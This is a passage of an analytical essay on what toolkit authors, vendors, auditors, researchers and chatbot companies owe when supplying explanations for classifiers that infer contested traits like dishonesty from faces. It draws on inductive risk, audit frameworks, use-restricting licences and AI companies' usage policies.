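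A toolkit author shouldn't be blamed for every use of a tool like Grad-CAM, because coloring a mouth implies nothing about honesty and the same code works on birds and X-rays. But the author also writes the documentation and picks the examples, and users would learn from a tutorial on a "trustworthiness" score that such scores are normal to explain. The neutrality of tools doesn't excuse the other providers much, since they supply explanations for particular labels and know what those labels are called.

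The second premise is harder to defend than it looks. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) describe explanations that unintentionally misled people. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots differed only in how they explained their actions. One listed the numbers it used to rate its possible moves, without indicating which number belonged to which move. People with a background in AI found this robot the least understandable but thought it more intelligent, because they associated numbers with logical thinking. People without that background also thought it intelligent, because they couldn't understand it.

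Ehsan and Riedl had presented the numbers in good faith, and they warn designers not to treat a lack of bad intent as an excuse. They also admit that nobody can yet predict when a given explanation will have such an effect. A provider can hardly have a duty to foresee what researchers can't. But it is enough to foresee the general risk. A restaurant doesn't know which customer has a nut allergy, and it still has reason to list the nuts. (Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, and *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that unscrupulous providers could exploit the trust they create.)

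The fourth premise depends on what the check involves. Let q be the chance that the label is bad, r the chance that a check would prevent the resulting harm, H the size of that harm and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

q × r × H > c

Suppose the hypothetical dishonesty classifier would keep 50 applicants from getting a job in its first year, at a loss of $10,000 each, so H is $500,000. If q is 10% and r is 50%, the check is worth up to $25,000. An analyst could find out in a day that the label "dishonest" means "photographed by the police". A validation study comparing scores with people's behavior might cost far more than $25,000, and the vendor who makes the claim should pay for it.

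The formula also explains why a toolkit author owes less than the analyst. The author would have to repeat the analyst's day of work for each of thousands of strangers, but a warning in the documentation takes an afternoon to write and reaches all of them.

Checking the worst labels takes little of the expertise in psychology that many providers will say they lack. Bowyer and colleagues needed no criminology to search a dataset's documentation for the word "convicted" and find that it wasn't there. Other checks do take expertise, such as deciding whether a personality questionnaire is a good enough standard for scoring job applicants. Lacking that expertise is a poor reason to supply the explanation anyway, because a provider can hire someone who has it or say plainly that nobody has checked.

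### How much evidence is enough

The philosophical idea of inductive risk is that the harm of being wrong should affect how much evidence people demand before they accept a claim. A simple calculation illustrates it. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, B the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and H the harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

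p > H / (B + H)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, p has to exceed 95%.

Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies the idea to two networks from her earlier comparison, the melanoma detector and Wang and Kosinski's orientation classifier. She argues that the orientation classifier must meet a higher standard, because gay people face discrimination in much of the world and people have used physiognomy to justify racism, sexism and eugenics. A claim based on physiognomy therefore needs more evidence than a competing theory before anyone adopts it.

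Critics of this view will say, correctly, that a claim's consequences have no bearing on whether it is true. The formula is consistent with this, because consequences don't change p, only how high p must be before someone acts. A researcher can therefore report a weak correlation between faces and political views exactly as found, but needs much stronger evidence before telling a campaign that conservatives can be recognized by their jaws.

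In Sullivan's account, higher stakes increase both the external burden of connecting the model with the phenomenon through independent evidence and the internal burden of verifying that an explanation is faithful to the model. If a reliable explanation method needs much more computing power than a less reliable one, researchers working on a high-risk model still have to use the reliable one.

She uses the orientation classifier as an example of what closer inspection can reveal, writing that saliency maps showed its emphasis on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. But the maps only marked regions such as the eyes and the hairline, and the evidence about make-up came from composite faces and a separate survey. Even a philosopher who studies the limits of such models can easily mistake evidence about a region for evidence about a feature.

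The dishonesty classifier already meets the internal burden because its map is perfectly faithful. A provider who began by testing the map would spend money confirming that the software responds to mouths. Checking the label first costs less, and if the label fails, the provider has no reason to test the map.

### Asking whether the product works at all

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argues that people who discuss the ethics of AI often skip this first step and assume that the system works. Explanations are one of its examples. Regulators usually want them to check the basis for a decision, "while assuming the systems work as intended". An explanation meant to teach people how to improve their chances, such as one that teaches an applicant marked down by the dishonesty classifier to smile, also assumes that the model works.

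Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 AI failures reported between 2012 and 2021 and sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. They call inferring criminality from appearance "conceptually impossible", meaning that the data have no plausible connection to the target, so no amount of engineering could help. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced their taxonomy.

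A provider doesn't need to show that reading character from faces is impossible, and probably no one can show that for every contested trait. Politics, for example, does correlate weakly with faces. Raji and colleagues concede that such general critiques can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. Basing the provider's duty on missing evidence instead avoids the argument about whether faces carry any information, because the provider only has to ask what the vendor has shown.

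Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, turn that question into a form for auditors of hiring software. They argue that nobody can usefully test whether a system works "as intended" if the intention rests on a false idea about people. An audit limited to bias would miss the problem, and could help a company with what they call accountability-washing. Their form has seven entries. This is how an auditor might fill it in for the dishonesty classifier:

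| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Dishonesty classifier |
| Stage of hiring | Screening |
| Goal | Reject dishonest applicants |
| Data | Police booking photographs and staff portraits |
| Function | Scores how much a face resembles the booking photographs |
| Assumption | Dishonesty shows in the face, and arrest is a fair record of it |
| Epistemological roots | Physiognomy |

The row for assumptions is the most useful, because an auditor can ask for evidence for each half of it. The last row records where the assumptions came from, which is a warning but not evidence against the product. Sloane and colleagues trace one company's game-based tests to eugenics, through the idea that ability is innate and tests can reveal it.

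They filled in their examples for four commercial products using public information and historical research, so an auditor could do much of this before signing a contract. They also suggest a test that outsiders can run. If a vendor assumes that personality is stable, its product should give a person the same score when the same résumé is submitted as a different file type. A different score would contradict the vendor's assumption, though getting the same score wouldn't show that it's valid.

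Sloane and colleagues want audit teams to include psychologists, social scientists and historians of science alongside lawyers and data scientists. They acknowledge that a company's own auditors can see the data and the model early but have reasons to want the company to do well. Outside auditors are more credible but have less access. The form is a proposal, and they leave the question of whether it reduces harm to later research.

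### What each provider should do

What providers owe should depend on the strength of the evidence and on how much they control.

| Provider | Before supplying an explanation | If there is no good evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit author | Warn that explanations don't validate labels; keep contested traits out of tutorials | Restrict such uses by licence, with an exception for critics |
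| Vendor | State the evidence for the label; publish null comparisons | Stop selling the product and tell its buyers |
| Auditor | Examine the label first; secure the right to publish | Refuse to certify, and report the finding |
| Researcher | Give the source of the labels beside the map; avoid causal captions | Leave out the map; correct or withdraw a published paper |
| Chatbot company | Have the model say what evidence links the face with the trait | Have the model refuse; suspend customers who sell such scores |

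The statement of evidence should come before the explanation, and it can be short. For the dishonesty classifier, it would read: "We labeled people dishonest if the police had photographed them. We have not tested whether the score predicts lying or theft." A buyer who read that first would be unlikely to find the red mouth impressive.

A caption should describe what the software did, for example "Covering the mouth changed the score more than covering any other region." A caption such as "Tight lips indicate dishonesty" is a causal story, or at least invites one. A null comparison sets the product's accuracy and map beside those of a classifier trained on an arbitrary grouping of the same photographs. Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that make people reflect instead of accepting the answer, for example by asking what-if questions. A vendor could ask recruiters what the score would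 have been if the applicant had smiled.

Refusing to supply explanations is more controversial, because people judged by a system are entitled to reasons. Pasquale makes that case for suspects, and Illinois law gives applicants the right to learn "what general types of characteristics" the software uses (quoted in Grenier and Chartier-Edwards, 2024). This entitlement belongs to the applicant and arises once somebody uses the score. A provider can decline to produce heat maps for a sales brochure and still tell a rejected applicant that the software scored their mouth and that nobody has shown the score to measure honesty. The applicant needs both facts to contest the decision.

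Refusing to supply explanations could also make faults harder to find. Without Grad-CAM, Rasmussen and colleagues might never have noticed that their network relied on shirt collars. This is a strong objection to refusing every request, so providers should distinguish between requests. An explanation for a journalist, a regulator or a skeptical tester can reveal a fault, while one for a product page mostly helps to sell the product. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since vendors also need explanations to debug their own software. Providers could supply explanations for debugging on condition that the vendor doesn't use them in advertising.

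To warn people that AI can predict a trait from faces, researchers need only report how accurate it is, measured against a sound label. Kosinski and his colleagues defend their work on sexual orientation and politics with an argument researchers sometimes make, that they have to demonstrate a dangerous capability in order to warn people about it. But they could have given the same warning without the hormone theory, and without releasing anything that would help others repeat the predictions on real people. If the label is bad, as with criminality, there is no capability to warn about except the ability to make a false accusation look technical.

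Providers vary most in their power to withdraw an explanation. A chatbot company can change its model for everyone, but a toolkit author can't recall code that people have already copied. An auditor's power falls between the two. ORCAA's 2020 finding on fairness was still in HireVue's explainability statement in 2025. An auditor could prevent this by putting the scope and an expiry date into any sentence the client may quote. Auditors also need to plan for their duty to report. Raji and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose the results of internal audits, and nobody obliges them to, so an outside auditor who signs a confidentiality clause without exceptions may have to stay silent while a client keeps selling a product that failed.

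Vendors have the most knowledge and control, and they face the clearest legal risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive, according to Raji and colleagues. The claim can be implicit in the product's design. A heat map headed "signs of dishonesty" might count, though the agency would have to make that case. Warranty law offers less protection, because it mainly covers whoever bought the product and limits compensation roughly to the price. An employer that bought the product might get its money back, but the applicants it rejected would probably get nothing.

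### Documentation, codes and licences

Toolkit developers have done the most to address causal captions. The documentation of SHAP, a popular toolkit that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, includes an article warning readers to be careful about drawing causal conclusions from predictive models. This is good advice, but it doesn't deal with bad labels, and nobody has to follow it. SHAP uses the MIT licence, and as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, common open-source licences like this one don't restrict how people use the software.

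Professional codes cover more of the duties in general terms. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, tells members in its 2018 code of ethics to evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, work only in areas where they are competent, and report signs of risks that might cause harm. An auditor who certified the dishonesty classifier without looking at the labels would arguably break the first rule. But the code binds only members, and the heaviest penalty is loss of membership, which isn't required to sell software.

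Licences look more promising because they are legal documents. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers use them to make responsible use "legally enforceable". One result was the Responsible AI Source Code License, whose text in ScanCode LicenseDB forbids using the software to predict the likelihood that a person has committed a crime "based on the person's facial attributes". An earlier version ends the licence if somebody does so. Read literally, such a clause could also have stopped Bowyer and colleagues from building their deliberately flawed classifier with the licensed code, so such restrictions need an exception for critics.

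Other licences are less specific. McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences and found that most prohibit discrimination and breaking the law. BigScience's licence for the language model BLOOM also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Only Meta's licence for Llama 2 restricted using personal information to infer more about someone without their consent, which would cover orientation or personality. Open-source advocates object to all such clauses, because free software must by definition be free to run for any purpose. They are right that the clauses can cause practical problems, since a developer who wants to combine two licensed programs may find that the terms conflict. But nobody has to publish code under an open-source licence, and an author who doesn't want to help with face reading may prohibit that use.

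Developers mostly choose not to restrict how their models are used. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* that 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had licences with such restrictions, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The restricted share had fallen from 24% in January 2024, although the number of restricted models had grown.

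Enforcement is weaker still. Software can detect that a product contains licensed code but is much less able to detect how the product uses it, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". The restrictions also tend to be dropped before they reach users. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that licences written specifically for AI were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's AI-specific terms.

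These figures count labels, so the original terms may still bind a developer who dropped them. But a developer who never sees a ban on judging faces is unlikely to obey it, and even large organizations neglect terms that are far easier to follow. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organizations had released under permissive licences, and only seven included both the licence text and the copyright notice.

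### What the chatbot companies forbid

Companies that run their own models can enforce rules more easily, because customers need continued access to them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. They also forbid predicting crime solely from someone's traits or a profile. Some of this closely follows European law, and OpenAI's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the same kinds of use for customers. As worded, the policy rules out the dishonesty classifier and nearly every other system that scores a contested trait from a face.

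Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids inferring race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data. It also forbids most emotion recognition and any use that suggests whom the police should investigate or arrest. Honesty and personality are not on the biometric list. The policy does prohibit scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent", so an employer that notified applicants might be allowed to score them.

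That employer would also have to tell applicants that AI was involved in the decision, and a qualified person would have to review each recommendation. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. For a dishonesty score based on a face, it is hard to think who would qualify. If Anthropic applied the definition strictly, it would amount to a ban, but in practice a recruiter with ten years' experience would probably count.

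Both companies monitor use and can suspend accounts. OpenAI lets customers appeal, and both may make exceptions for government customers. Neither policy reports how often the company has acted against face reading, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules are enforced.

The policies also restrict customers' conduct more than the models' output. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, models from both companies readily judged artificial faces. The researchers classified no real person, so they may not have broken any rule, but the models may well judge real faces that a recruiter uploads.

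Neither policy treats a written reason as a risk in itself. Anthropic exempts explaining a decision that a qualified person has already given someone, provided the explanation adds no new high-risk recommendation. This sensibly allows a patient to get help with a doctor's letter, but it could also let a manager who rejected an applicant on a hunch about their face ask a chatbot to write up the reasons. The companies could test for this with the artificial faces that researchers already use, and publish how often their models refuse to judge a face and how often they supply a reason.
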